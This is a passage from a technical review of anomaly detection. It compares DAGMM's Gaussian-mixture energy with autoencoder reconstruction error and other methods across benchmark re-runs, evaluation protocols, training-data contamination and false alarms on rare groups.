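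A typicality test flags energies that are far from the average in either direction. Researchers proposed it partly because image generators sometimes assign high likelihood to images unlike their training data. The test would flag the centre in 64 dimensions, but it can still miss very strange codes. If one of the 64 coordinates is 8 and the others are 0, then $\frac{1}{2}\|z\|^2$ is exactly 32, the average energy, even though that coordinate is eight standard deviations from its mean. Le Lan and Dinh show that typicality also depends on the choice of coordinates. An invertible map can make the normal data uniform, and then every point in the data's range has the same density and passes the test.

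### What joint energy repairs

Joint energy detects extrapolation such as (10, 0) from the code, provided the code is outside the range the mixture covers. It also detects inputs whose codes fall in gaps between clusters, if the mixture has enough components to assign those gaps low density. The error features let it detect anomalies that share a normal input's code. It misses anomalies whose code and error are both ordinary. The artificial image that mixed a 0 and a 1 may be close to such a case, because its code lay where the two classes meet. Bouman and Heskes conclude from their experiments that latent distances and densities do not always work either, although they report no energies for these images.

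That image might still be detectable, because its error was far lower than normal. DAGMM uses the size of the error as a feature, and a Gaussian fitted to it gives high energy to values far from the mean on either side. In the linear model with 144 inputs and a code of 32 numbers, a normal residual contains noise in 112 directions, so its length is about $10.6\sigma$, with a standard deviation of $0.7\sigma$. An input with no residual is then about 15 standard deviations below the mean. A mixture fitted to residual lengths would give such an input a very high energy, although the exact energy of probabilistic PCA would be lowest for it. This could also cause false alarms on simple but legitimate inputs that the network reconstructs unusually well, such as a plainly drawn 1.

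The joint energy still depends on the choice of coordinates, and the error features add to this dependence. For example, replacing the relative distance with its logarithm would change the joint energies and could change their ranking. When the codes are high-dimensional, an anomaly near the centre of a mixture component can still receive a low energy unless its reconstruction error is also unusual.

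Joint energy also ignores the direction of the residual. The squared error is 1 whether noise shifts each of 100 pixels by 0.1 or a defect shifts a single pixel by 1. If the two inputs have the same code and both residuals are perpendicular to the reconstruction, their relative distances and cosine similarities also match. Their joint energies are then identical, even though a shift of 1 in a single pixel is ten standard deviations of the noise.

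## Experiments on tabular data: the original results and later re-runs

DAGMM beat a plain autoencoder in the 2018 experiment that introduced it, but when other researchers repeated the comparison, the plain autoencoder usually did better. DAGMM should do better if joint energy detects nearly everything that latent-only energy and reconstruction error detect separately. The experiments below use tables of records, such as network connections or patients' measurements, and most train on normal data only.

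### The 2018 experiment

Zong and colleagues used four data sets:

| Data set | Records | Attributes | Share of anomalies | Anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDDCUP | 494,021 | 120 | 20% | legitimate connections |
| Thyroid | 3,772 | 6 | 2.5% | patients with an overactive thyroid |
| Arrhythmia | 452 | 274 | 15% | the rarest types of heart rhythm |
| KDDCUP-Rev | 121,597 | 120 | 20% | attacks |

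Four-fifths of the KDDCUP records are attacks, so Zong and colleagues treated attacks as the normal data and legitimate connections, the smaller class, as the anomalies. KDDCUP-Rev makes attacks the anomalies by keeping every legitimate connection but only one randomly chosen attack for every four legitimate connections.

The original results are averages over 20 runs. Each run used a random half of the records for training, with the anomalies removed, and the other half for testing. The threshold was based on the known share of anomalies. On KDDCUP, for example, the detector flagged the 20% of test records with the highest energy. Since it flags as many records as there are anomalies, each false alarm means one missed anomaly, and precision, recall and F1 are equal. A detector with random scores would get an F1 equal to the share of anomalies, which is 0.20 on the two network sets, 0.15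 on Arrhythmia and 0.025 on Thyroid.

Besides DAGMM, they tested versions with parts removed or replaced. Three of these rows matter most for comparing the scores:

| F1 | KDDCUP | Thyroid | Arrhythmia | KDDCUP-Rev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained autoencoder, reconstruction error | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| Same autoencoder, mixture fitted by EM in a second stage | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
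| DAGMM, joint training | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.94 |

Adding a mixture in a second stage clearly helped only on Thyroid. It made little difference on KDDCUP and Arrhythmia, and on KDDCUP-Rev it cut F1 from 0.78 to 0.28, not far above chance. The drop is surprising because the mixture received the error features as well as the code, so it had much the same information as the method in the first row. Part of the drop came from fitting the mixture with EM. When Zong and colleagues used their estimation network instead, still training in two stages, F1 on KDDCUP-Rev was 0.63.

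The large gains from joint training came on the two network sets, which share the same source. On the medical sets, the differences amount to a few patients. Half of Thyroid contains about 46 anomalies, so the gap of 0.02 between the second and third rows is about one patient. Half of Arrhythmia contains about 33, so DAGMM's lead of 0.06 over reconstruction error is about two patients. An average over 20 runs can establish differences that small, but the paper doesn't report the spreads needed to judge them.

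None of the versions scored inputs using only the energy of a properly trained autoencoder's latent code. One came close by dropping the reconstruction loss and using the energy as the score, and its F1 stayed below 0.30 on all four data sets. But nothing in its training made the code preserve the input, so its low F1 is weak evidence of how well a good autoencoder's code would work. The experiment therefore cannot separate the code's contribution to DAGMM's advantage from that of the error features.

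### A re-run under one protocol

Alvarez and colleagues re-implemented DAGMM and compared it with a plain autoencoder and ten other methods. They trained on half of the normal records and tested on the other half and all the anomalies. They treated the rarer class as positive when computing F1 and recommended choosing the threshold that gives each method its highest F1. The table gives averages and standard deviations over 20 runs. The CSE-CIC-IDS2018 dataset contains 16 million records from a simulated company network under seven kinds of attack.

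| Data set | F1, autoencoder | F1, DAGMM | AUROC, autoencoder | AUROC, DAGMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDDCUP | 0.932 ± 0.020 | 0.959 ± 0.014 | 0.982 ± 0.000 | 0.991 ± 0.003 |
| NSL-KDD | 0.961 ± 0.001 | 0.853 ± 0.074 | 0.985 ± 0.002 | 0.940 ± 0.036 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 0.715 ± 0.005 | 0.558 ± 0.053 | 0.882 ± 0.018 | 0.667 ± 0.083 |
| Arrhythmia | 0.615 ± 0.025 | 0.506 ± 0.047 | 0.817 ± 0.006 | 0.689 ± 0.029 |
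| Thyroid | 0.590 ± 0.015 | 0.486 ± 0.080 | 0.951 ± 0.008 | 0.843 ± 0.026 |

The autoencoder had the best F1 on every data set except KDDCUP, by about 0.10 to 0.16. On all five data sets, the method with the best F1 also had the best AUROC and AUPRC, so the result does not depend on the choice of threshold.

DAGMM's F1 scores hardly changed from 2018, going from 0.94 to 0.96 on KDDCUP, from 0.50 to 0.51 on Arrhythmia and from 0.48 to 0.49 on Thyroid. The autoencoder's F1 rose much more, from 0.73 to 0.93 on KDDCUP, from 0.44 to 0.62 on Arrhythmia and from 0.20 to 0.59 on Thyroid. The two papers' results therefore differ mainly in how well the autoencoder baseline performs.

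The new test procedure explains only a little of this. Including all the anomalies in the test set makes a high F1 easier to reach. An F1 of 0.20 on Thyroid corresponds to about 9 detected anomalies and 37 false alarms in the 2018 test. With twice as many anomalies and the same threshold, the F1 would rise to about 0.24, far short of 0.59. A more favourable threshold may have raised it further. The networks also differed. Zong and colleagues compressed the six Thyroid attributes to one number, while Alvarez and colleagues compressed them to two. Alvarez and colleagues also used one more latent dimension on KDDCUP and Arrhythmia than the 2018 networks had. An extra dimension can matter a lot when the code has only one or two.

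Their autoencoder also differed from their DAGMM in more than the missing mixture. On every data set except Thyroid, its code had one more dimension than DAGMM's, and on KDDCUP and NSL-KDD it trained for 100 passes through the data, compared with 200 for DAGMM. The comparison shows that a plain autoencoder can beat DAGMM, but it does not isolate what the mixture contributes. Thyroid comes closest to a controlled test, since both methods used two latent dimensions and 5,000 passes, and there the autoencoder scored 0.10 higher.

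All 20 runs used the same division into training and test records, so the spreads measure only the randomness of training. A different division could change the results, especially on Arrhythmia, which has 66 anomalies. The paper lists different settings for each data set but describes no separate validation set. If those settings were chosen using test results, all the scores are somewhat too high, and the methods that received more tuning benefited most.

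### Other methods in the same re-run

On the medical data, methods without neural networks outperformed the autoencoder. On Thyroid, a one-class support vector machine reached an F1 of 0.681, and the local outlier factor, which compares the density around each point with the density around its neighbours, reached 0.686. The support vector machine also did slightly better than the autoencoder on Arrhythmia, with an F1 of 0.635. Alvarez and colleagues conclude more generally that baselines with well-chosen settings do better than earlier papers had reported.

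The memory module described earlier also did not consistently improve detection. Its F1 was within 0.03 of the plain autoencoder's on four data sets, sometimes above and sometimes below. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, its F1 was 0.599, compared with 0.715 for the plain autoencoder. A limited set of prototypes may poorly represent the many kinds of legitimate traffic in this data set, but Alvarez and colleagues did not test that explanation.

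Adding a self-organising map to DAGMM raised its F1 on NSL-KDD from 0.853 to 0.956 and cut the standard deviation from 0.074 to 0.003. This agrees with the improvement originally reported on the same data. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, however, the map lowered F1 from 0.558 to 0.441.

Some of these F1 scores are close to what a detector would get by flagging every record. Such a detector has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of anomalies in the test set. When the test set contains all the anomalies and half of the normal records, that share is 65% on NSL-KDD, so flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.79. DAGMM's 0.853 is only modestly better. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018 the share is 29%, and flagging everything gives 0.45. DAGMM with the map scores just below that.

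The threshold that maximises F1 can never do worse than flagging every input, so Alvarez and colleagues evidently did not always use it. AUROC is therefore the safer basis for comparison on this data set, and the autoencoder still scores well above DAGMM on it, at 0.882 against 0.667.

### One network scored in two ways

A deep structured energy-based model (DSEBM) allows a closer comparison because a single trained network provides both an energy and a reconstruction error. It has no Gaussian mixture, and the network outputs each input's energy directly. Moving the input one step in the direction in which the energy falls fastest gives its reconstruction, so the squared reconstruction error is the squared length of the energy's gradient. The reconstruction error therefore measures how steeply the energy changes around an input, and it would be low where the energy is high but nearly constant.

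Alvarez and colleagues found that the choice of score made little difference:

| Data set | F1, energy | F1, reconstruction error | AUROC, energy | AUROC, reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDDCUP | 0.966 | 0.980 | 0.986 | 0.990 |
| NSL-KDD | 0.946 | 0.955 | 0.980 | 0.983 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 0.439 | 0.407 | 0.707 | 0.727 |
| Arrhythmia | 0.599 | 0.601 | 0.801 | 0.804 |
| Thyroid | 0.238 | 0.236 | 0.851 | 0.856 |

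Reconstruction error has the higher AUROC on all five data sets, but never by more than 0.02. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, energy has the higher F1, but both methods score below the 0.45 that flagging every input would give, so neither is a useful detector at the chosen threshold. These results also use a different kind of energy from that of a Gaussian mixture. They suggest only that a learned density does not necessarily beat reconstruction error when the same network supplies both.

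Published results for DSEBM also vary widely. With reconstruction error as the score, its F1 in the 2018 paper was 0.20 on KDDCUP, 0.15 on Arrhythmia and 0.04 on Thyroid, nearly the same as for random scores. In the re-run, its F1 on KDDCUP was 0.98. DAGMM's wide margin over this baseline in 2018 is therefore weak evidence for DAGMM. One likely cause of the discrepancy is network size, because the latent layer for KDDCUP had one unit in 2018 and 512 in the re-run.

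On Thyroid, the inventors of DSEBM reported an F1 of 0.84 for the method, Zong and colleagues 0.04, and Alvarez and colleagues 0.24. Alvarez and colleagues also ran the DSEBM code released with another paper and got results closer to their own than to those printed in that paper. Later papers had copied the 2018 figures into their own comparisons, so the same weak baseline in several papers may come from a single experiment.

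### Forty data sets

In *Comparison of Anomaly Detectors*, Škvára, Franců and colleagues compared 24 methods on 40 tabular data sets. They used 60% of the normal records for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, and divided the anomalies between validation and testing. For each method, they sampled 100 random combinations of settings on each of five random divisions of every data set, and measured AUROC.

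The final settings were chosen in two ways. The first used half of the anomalies as labelled validation examples and selected the settings with the highest AUROC on them. The second used no anomalies. Older methods kept their default settings, and deep methods used the model that gave normal validation records the lowest anomaly scores.

The table shows average ranks over the 40 data sets, where 1 is best and 24 is worst. Two methods first train a variational autoencoder and then apply a simpler detector to its codes.

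| Method | Rank, tuned with known anomalies | Rank, tuned without anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| One-class support vector machine | 2.9 | 6.0 |
| Variational autoencoder | 6.5 | 10.4 |
| Support vector machine on the autoencoder's codes | 6.8 | 11.6 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 8.4 | 6.0 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours among the codes | 11.0 | 10.7 |
| DAGMM | 19.8 | 19.7 |

DAGMM came second to last in both settings. The comparison doesn't include a plain autoencoder, but the variational autoencoder is a close substitute, and most of its better-performing versions used reconstruction error as the score. On Arrhythmia, with known anomalies for tuning, the variational autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.60 for DAGMM. On a larger thyroid data set, it had 0.92 and DAGMM had 0.67. Both reached 0.89 on a set of mammography records.

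The two-stage methods are this study's closest equivalent to latent-only energy. They score an input by where its code lies among the codes of normal inputs, but without a Gaussian mixture. Neither ranked better than the variational autoencoder's own scores. Measuring distance to neighbours also worked better on the original attributes than on the codes. This fits the earlier point that a detector using only the code cannot recover what the encoder discards.

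Škvára and colleagues tested the theory more directly with the score of Pidhorskyi and colleagues, which combines the latent density, the decoder's stretching factors and the reconstruction error. It did not perform well. The best score was usually a sampled reconstruction error, computed by drawing many codes from the encoder's distribution for each input and averaging the resulting reconstruction scores. The combined score was also the slowest, with an average prediction time of 57 seconds per data set, compared with 19 seconds for the sampled error and 0.15 seconds for the ordinary reconstruction error. A correct decomposition of the density therefore gave no practical advantage, perhaps because errors in the estimated Jacobian outweighed the information the Jacobian added.

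They also tried replacing the single Gaussian distribution that a variational autoencoder imposes on its codes with a learned mixture of Gaussians. This brought no clear benefit, except in an adversarial autoencoder, which trains a second network to check whether the codes follow the chosen distribution.

The choice of data sets probably helped methods based on density and distance. Only eight of the 40 sets have a natural anomaly class, such as a disease or an attack. The others come from classification data, with anomalies chosen to be easy or moderately hard to distinguish statistically from the normal class. Density should work well on such anomalies, which makes DAGMM's low rank more striking.

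### Why DAGMM ranked so low

Škvára and colleagues could not explain DAGMM's poor rank and attributed it to differences in the experimental environment. Their program is unlikely to be wrong, because they report matching the original paper's performance with it. They suspect that the two safeguards against singular covariance matrices contributed to the poor rank. The variance penalty favours broad components that may be less sensitive to anomalies, and one fixed constant added to every variance cannot suit every data set.

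The search by Škvára and colleagues may have made the first problem worse. They tried penalty weights of 0.005, 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 and 1. The smallest was the original value, which the developer of the TensorFlow implementation found too large. Early stopping may also have mattered, since they ended training once the loss on normal validation records had not improved for 200 iterations. However, Alvarez and colleagues trained DAGMM on Arrhythmia for 10,000 passes through the data, and its AUROC of 0.69 was still well below the autoencoder's.

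The rule for tuning without anomalies suits DAGMM particularly badly. Energies from different encoders are not comparable, so the rule may choose a model with small codes over one that detects more anomalies. But this cannot be the main reason for DAGMM's low rank, because it did just as badly when it was tuned using labelled anomalies.

Another possible cause is that normal data do not form Gaussian groups. Datta, Muthiah and Ramakrishnan (2021), in *Detecting Anomalies Through Contrast in Heterogeneous Data*, illustrate this with normal data in two clusters drawn from skewed Gamma distributions and anomalies drawn from two Gaussians. A mixture with two Gaussian components had an average precision below 0.5. Distance to the nearest of two k-means centres reached 0.86, although it ignores the shape of the clusters. With a single centre, the same method fell to 0.2, so the number of clusters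 mattered as much as the choice of method.

Datta and colleagues then trained a classifier to separate the normal points from random points placed where normal data were absent, and it reached 0.92. They used the true distributions to place those points, which is impossible with real data. The example also does not show that Gaussian mixtures must fail on skewed clusters, because using several components per cluster, as Apartsin and Aperstein did, might have fit the skewed shape. A joint encoder could in principle reshape the clusters to suit the mixture, but the results on real data suggest this does not reliably improve detection.

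### Differences between training runs

DAGMM's results depend heavily on the random seed, which determines the initial weights and the order of the training batches. Škvára and colleagues reached the original performance with some seeds but found high variance between seeds, and they note that other implementations had shown the same inconsistency. The numerical failures described earlier are an extreme form of this problem, but runs that finish normally also vary widely.

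In the re-run by Alvarez and colleagues on NSL-KDD, the autoencoder's average F1 was 0.108 higher than DAGMM's. The standard deviation across runs was 0.074 for DAGMM and 0.001 for the autoencoder. With 20 runs, the standard error of DAGMM's average is about 0.017, much smaller than the gap between the methods. A single run could still mislead, since about 7% of DAGMM runs would beat the autoencoder's average if the F1 scores follow a Gaussian distribution. Under the same assumption, the best of ten runs would beat it about half the time, so a researcher who tried ten seeds and reported only the best could easily conclude that DAGMM is better.

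Škvára and colleagues drew a new seed with each combination of settings, so when they used labelled validation anomalies to select the best runs, they selected favourable seeds as well as favourable settings. This should have helped an erratic method such as DAGMM more than a stable one, yet DAGMM still ranked second to last. In deployment, an operator without labelled anomalies has no dependable way to tell a good DAGMM run from a bad one, a problem that does not arise with an autoencoder whose F1 varies by 0.001. DAGMM's loss is a poor guide to which runs are good, for the reason given above.

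### How the test procedure can reverse a ranking

Two detectors can change places without any change in their scores. Suppose that a test set contains 900 normal inputs and 100 anomalies, and that two invented detectors perform as follows:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalies detected, out of 100 | 60 | 90 |
| False alarms, out of 900 | 20 | 70 |
| F1, anomalies as the positive class | 0.67 | 0.69 |
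| F1, normal inputs as the positive class | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| F1, anomalies positive, half of the anomalies discarded | 0.60 | 0.55 |

Detector B scores higher in the third row. Making normal inputs the positive class puts detector A ahead, because B's 70 false alarms then count as missed positives and the 30 more anomalies it finds raise its F1 only slightly. Discarding half of the anomalies also puts A ahead, because B then has more false alarms relative to its detections. The two columns could describe one detector at two thresholds.

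Published comparisons differ in all these respects. Alvarez and colleagues describe one group of papers that puts every anomaly in the test set and another that discards the anomalies from the training half. They place DAGMM in the first group, but the procedure described in the 2018 DAGMM paper fits the second. They also criticise one paper for printing results from the two procedures side by side. Other papers use test sets with equal numbers of normal and anomalous inputs, which raises F1 further.

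The choice of positive class matters most when anomalies are very rare. On Thyroid, where 97.5% of patients are normal, a program that calls every patient normal has an F1 of about 0.99 if normal is the positive class. With normal as the positive class, the published F1 scores for DAGMM with the self-organising map were 0.91 and 0.99 on the two medical data sets. Alvarez and colleagues obtained 0.47 and 0.60 when they made anomalies the positive class.

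Papers can also differ on which records count as anomalies. Škvára and colleagues treat the 396,742 attacks in KDDCUP as anomalies, so 80% of the records are anomalous. In the re-run by Alvarez and colleagues, the share is 20%, so legitimate connections must have been the anomalies, as in 2018. On Arrhythmia, Škvára and colleagues count 206 anomalous patients, while Alvarez and colleagues count 66. Such results are not comparable even when both are reported as AUROC, because the detectors are solving different problems.

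Two detectors can have similar F1 scores but behave very differently, depending on their thresholds. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the support vector machine had an F1 of 0.454 and DROCC had 0.456. The support vector machine detected 31% of the attacks, and 93% of its alarms were correct. DROCC detected nearly all the attacks because it flagged nearly everything, and only 30% of its alarms were correct. An analyst could use the support vector machine to find some attacks reliably, but DROCC would be of no use. Setting each threshold from the known share of anomalies would have made each detector's precision equal to its recall, and would probably have separated the two detectors' scores clearly.

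Access to known anomalies during tuning can reverse a ranking even when every paper reports AUROC. In the results of Škvára and colleagues, the variational autoencoder ranked ahead of nearest-neighbour distance when half of the anomalies were available for choosing settings (6.5 against 8.4, where lower is better), but behind it when none were (10.4 against 6.0). The autoencoder has many more settings to choose from, so it gains more from labels. When only a few anomalies were available, many methods did worse than when their settings were chosen without any, probably because the settings overfit those few examples.

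A method's rank also depends on the range of settings that researchers try. The support vector machine's average rank of 2.9 came from searching over several kernels, the functions it uses to measure similarity. With the most common kernel and one fixed setting, its average rank worsened to 8.1, behind the variational autoencoder. Researchers who tune their own method thoroughly but leave the support vector machine at its defaults can therefore report an advantage that would disappear if they tuned both equally.

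Many of the differences between leading methods are too small to show which method is better. Škvára and colleagues estimate that if the gap of 3.6 ranks between the support vector machine and the variational autoencoder persisted, they would need another 51 data sets to establish that the support vector machine is better. The gap between the variational autoencoder and DAGMM is 13.3 ranks with labelled anomalies and 9.3 without, so it is much less likely to result from the particular data sets they chose.

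### Larger benchmarks

The ADBench benchmark compares 30 detectors on 57 data sets. No unsupervised method was significantly better than all the others, and DAGMM did worse than many older methods that use no neural network. ADBench attributes this to the difficulty of training and tuning deep detectors without labels. That explanation is consistent with the smaller studies, where results varied with the random seed and were sensitive to settings.

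Bouman, Bukhsh and Heskes (*Journal of Machine Learning Research*, 2024) compared more than 30 methods on 52 tabular data sets and divided the data sets into two groups. In one, anomalies lie in regions that are sparse compared with their immediate surroundings, and nearest-neighbour distance works best. In the other, anomalies lie in regions that are sparse compared with the data as a whole, and the best method is the extended isolation forest, which measures how many random cuts it takes to separate a point from the rest. Bouman and colleagues consider these two methods sufficient for the whole collection, so they see no need for an autoencoder or a Gaussian mixture on such data.

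Both benchmarks leave anomalies in the training data, so their conditions differ from those of the 2018 experiment. The re-runs on clean data are better evidence on whether DAGMM beats reconstruction error, and they mostly favour reconstruction error. The benchmarks do give someone choosing a detector for tabular records a reason to try the older methods first. These methods also have few settings, and nearest-neighbour distance gives the same result on every run.

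## Contaminated training data and rare normal inputs

Benchmarks with clean training data leave out a problem that most users of a detector face. Suppose that 1% of the connections in the office network's training month form their own small cluster, which may come from the backup system or from an intruder. Without labels, the training data can be identical in both cases. Any method that learns only from the connections then gives the cluster the same scores in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. *TailedCore* (Jung, Park and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about factory photographs, where the features of a rarely photographed product are as rare as those of a defect.

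### How a mixture scores a small cluster

If the cluster has its own component with a weight of 0.01, the weight term described earlier raises its energy by only 3.9 compared with a component of weight 0.5 and equal covariance. That difference can still matter if energies vary little within a component, but they vary more when the code has more dimensions.

The table below assumes two common groups, each with a weight of 0.495, and a rare group with a weight of 0.01. The groups are well separated and have equal covariances, and the threshold flags 1% of all inputs from the three groups.

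| Latent dimensions | Flagged, common groups | Flagged, rare group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 57% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 25% |
| 32 | 1.0% | 5% |

The last column is the share of the rare group that the detector flags, which is the false-alarm rate if the group is legitimate and the detection rate if it consists of attacks.

Covariances are rarely equal, and automated attacks can produce nearly identical connections. If the attack cluster's standard deviation in each of two latent dimensions is a tenth of the other clusters', the log-determinant term lowers its energy by 4.6. This more than offsets the cluster's low weight, so the attacks would score as more normal than most legitimate traffic.

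A mixture with too few components behaves differently. If we add codes close to 0 to the earlier example with components at −3 and 3, so that they make up 1% of the training data, EM with two components assigns them to the broader component at −3, whose standard deviation grows from 0.2 to 0.46. With three components, the added codes get their own component, with a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Code | Energy, no training codes near 0 | Energy, 1% near 0, two components | Energy, 1% near 0, three components |
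|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 112.5 | 21.0 | 3.2 |
| −2 | 12.5 | 2.9 | 12.5 |

With two components, the small cluster keeps a very high energy, which is useful if it consists of attacks. However, the widened component makes other anomalies harder to detect. The code −2 was five standard deviations from the nearest mean before the contamination and about two after it.

### How an autoencoder treats a small cluster

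An autoencoder is trained to minimise the average error, so a group that makes up 1% of the inputs has little influence on the weights. *Enhancing Fairness in Autoencoders for Node-Level Graph Anomaly Detection* (2025) gives this as a reason why such models represent minority groups poorly. According to the linear analysis by Yamaç and colleagues, if only 1% of the inputs vary in a direction, their variance in it must be more than 100 times the variance in a direction that all groups share for the first direction to take priority in a narrow code.

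A rare group can still be easy to reconstruct if it follows regularities that the network has already learned from the common groups, or if it is so uniform that a few examples are enough. Conversely, common inputs can be hard to reconstruct. *Unsupervised anomaly detection in MeV ultrafast electron diffraction* (2025) suggests that some anomalous images are too complex for the network to learn, in which case even a large number of them in the training set would not harm detection. The paper offers this as a possible explanation of its results and does not test it separately.

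An autoencoder can learn a network attack from a small amount of contaminated training data. Nkashama, Soltani and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Unsupervised Learning Algorithms for Intrusion Detection Systems*, trained an autoencoder on normal traffic from CSE-CIC-IDS2018 plus 1% of Bot attacks, which come from remotely controlled machines. It then missed every Bot attack in the test. An intruder who can add a little attack traffic to the training data could therefore go unnoticed later.

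### Contamination experiments

Zong and colleagues trained DAGMM on KDDCUP data with anomalies mixed in, and it withstood the contamination better than a one-class support vector machine. As contamination rose from 1% to 5%, DAGMM's F1 fell from 0.927 to 0.857, while the support vector machine's fell from 0.695 to 0.172. The comparison did not include plain reconstruction error.

Nkashama and colleagues made that comparison with six deep detectors and three sets of network records. They trained on half of the normal records and added attacks until attacks made up 0%, 5%, 8% or 12% of the training set. The added attacks came from a reserve of 20% or 40% of all attacks, so the composition of the test set stayed the same at every contamination level. They ran each test 20 times, each with a new random split of the data. They used a labelled fifth of the test set to find the threshold with the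 best F1 and computed the results on the rest.

The table gives average F1 scores. DUAD is an autoencoder that repeatedly discards suspicious training data.

| Data set | Contamination | DAGMM | Autoencoder | DUAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDDCUP | 0% | 0.938 | 0.938 | 0.966 |
| | 5% | 0.763 | 0.827 | 0.936 |
| | 12% | 0.407 | 0.699 | 0.880 |
| NSL-KDD | 0% | 0.860 | 0.941 | 0.917 |
| | 5% | 0.847 | 0.841 | 0.917 |
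| | 12% | 0.777 | 0.811 | 0.915 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 0% | 0.417 | 0.630 | 0.675 |
| | 5% | 0.304 | 0.531 | 0.565 |
| | 12% | 0.159 | 0.420 | 0.437 |

On KDDCUP, DAGMM and the autoencoder start with similar F1 scores, but DAGMM's falls more than twice as much as contamination rises to 12%. On NSL-KDD, DAGMM's F1 falls less than the autoencoder's but is lower at both the start and the end. Given the share of attacks in the test sets, flagging every connection would give an F1 of about 0.4 on KDDCUP, 0.7 on NSL-KDD and 0.35 on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. At 12% contamination, DAGMM does no better than this baseline on KDDCUP and much worse on CSE-CIC-IDS2018.

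DAGMM's F1 also varied widely between runs. At 5% contamination on KDDCUP, its standard deviation was 0.209, compared with 0.083 for the autoencoder. The F1 of 0.857 that Zong and colleagues reported at this level is well within the range of single runs, but about two standard errors above the new average. As in their experiment, the records counted as "attacks" in KDDCUP are legitimate connections.

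Nkashama and colleagues attribute the collapse to contamination shifting the density estimate and moving normal inputs into low-density regions. The loss of weight alone cannot do this, because the energy of normal data rises by only 0.13 if they keep 88% of the total weight. It seems more likely that some components widened to cover the attacks, or that the attacks got their own component, since the network that Zong and colleagues used for KDDCUP has four. DAGMM also receives reconstruction-error features, so its detection also worsens when the autoencoder learns to reconstruct the attacks.

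Contamination does not affect all energy scores this way. DSEBM, whose network outputs an energy without a Gaussian mixture, fell only from 0.967 to 0.925 on KDDCUP at 12% contamination. It still detected 99% of the anomalies but raised more false alarms. But on NSL-KDD it fell from 0.934 to 0.785, a larger drop than DAGMM's.

### Remedies for contamination

DUAD assumes that anomalies vary more than normal data. It clusters the training set, keeps the low-variance clusters and trains an autoencoder on them. After a fixed number of passes, it clusters the whole training set again, this time by latent code, and selects the low-variance clusters again. The anomaly score is still the reconstruction error.

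The selection worked well on NSL-KDD, where F1 hardly changed. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, where some attacks closely resemble normal traffic, DUAD lost about as much as the ordinary autoencoder. Nkashama and colleagues also found that the repeated clustering made it very slow to train on large data sets. The selection rule implies that DUAD would keep a tight cluster of identical attacks and discard a legitimate group that varies a lot.

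Nkashama, Félicien and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning for Network Anomaly Detection under Data Contamination*, tried a simpler change. They added a penalty that pulls all latent codes towards a single centre $c$, which the network learns during training:

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\|z-c\|^2$$

The penalty is meant to pack normal codes densely around the centre and leave anomalies scattered. At 12% contamination, it raised the autoencoder's F1 from 0.699 to 0.933 on KDDCUP, from 0.813 to 0.918 on NSL-KDD and from 0.234 to 0.420 on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. It did not help DUAD on KDDCUP, where F1 was 0.913 without the penalty and 0.910 with it.

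These gains are uncertain. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the 2024 paper's averages for the autoencoder with the penalty are identical to the 2022 paper's averages for the ordinary autoencoder. The 2022 version already had a penalty on the latent code, which may explain the new label. On KDDCUP, however, the 2024 paper lists the 2022 averages under the version without the penalty, so it is unclear which loss produced which result. The DAGMM figures are also the same in both papers, so they do not count as a replication.

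The penalty's benefit is also doubtful in theory because, as with DAGMM's codes, the encoder can shrink all codes towards the centre while the decoder reverses the change. This makes the penalty small without altering any reconstruction. Any benefit must therefore come from the penalty's effect on training or from limits on the size of the weights.

In their 2024 paper, Nkashama and colleagues also tested methods on two sets of traffic from internet-connected devices. They chose the methods by their earlier ranking, so DAGMM was not included. NeuTraLAD, which learns to recognise transformed versions of each input, had the best F1 on clean data from one set, 0.852, but lost more than 30% at 12% contamination. Contamination affected the autoencoders with the latent penalty less on both sets.

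### False alarms on rare normal inputs

Ding, Xi and Akoglu (2024), in *Outlier Detection Bias Busted*, used simulated data to isolate the effect of group size. They drew two groups of 1,000 inputs from Gaussians, with the same share of anomalies in each, and then removed up to 80% of the second group at random. As the group shrank, an autoencoder flagged more of its normal inputs, because the group contributed less to the loss. The local outlier factor flagged the smaller group less often and the larger one more often. It compares each input with its neighbours, so inputs in a group that is sparse throughout do not look unusual.

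In another test, Ding and colleagues broke one group into many small clusters by changing some of its members' features. The local outlier factor flagged more and more of these legitimate clusters, and the autoencoder also raised more false alarms on them. The test did not include a Gaussian mixture. If the mixture had a component for each group, its energy score would adjust to the spread of a sparse group, but the group's low weight would still raise the score.

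In *Fair Anomaly Detection For Imbalanced Groups*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) counted false alarms in a set of handwritten digits, with 7,785 images from MNIST and 1,876 from USPS. Zeros were the anomalies, and the training data also contained them. Each method flagged the 1,200 images with the highest scores. The rates below are calculated from the published counts, assuming the group sizes include the zeros.

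| Method | False-alarm rate, MNIST | False-alarm rate, USPS | Zeros detected, both sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM, reconstruction of masked inputs | 1.3% | 41% | 39% |
| FairOD, autoencoder with fairness terms | 12.6% | 11.7% | 13% |
| FairAD, reweighted autoencoder | 2.6% | 9.3% | 73% |

MCM flagged about two in five ordinary USPS digits. FairOD treated the two sources almost equally, but only because it did no better than chance (zeros make up 12% of all the images). FairAD, the method Wu and colleagues propose, did much better on both counts, though its false-alarm rate was more than three times as high on USPS as on MNIST.

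Jung and colleagues combined rare groups with contamination. They trained one detector on photographs of 15 kinds of product, nine of which had a single training image each, and added defective images until these made up 10% of the training set. AUROC, averaged over five runs, was:

| Detector | Products with one training image | Products with all their training images |
|---|---|---|
| PaDiM, Gaussian density | 0.715 | 0.818 |
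| HVQ, reconstruction from a fixed set of codes | 0.742 | 0.902 |
| PatchCore, distance to stored image patches | 0.864 | 0.705 |
| SoftPatch, the same after removing outlying patches | 0.607 | 0.975 |
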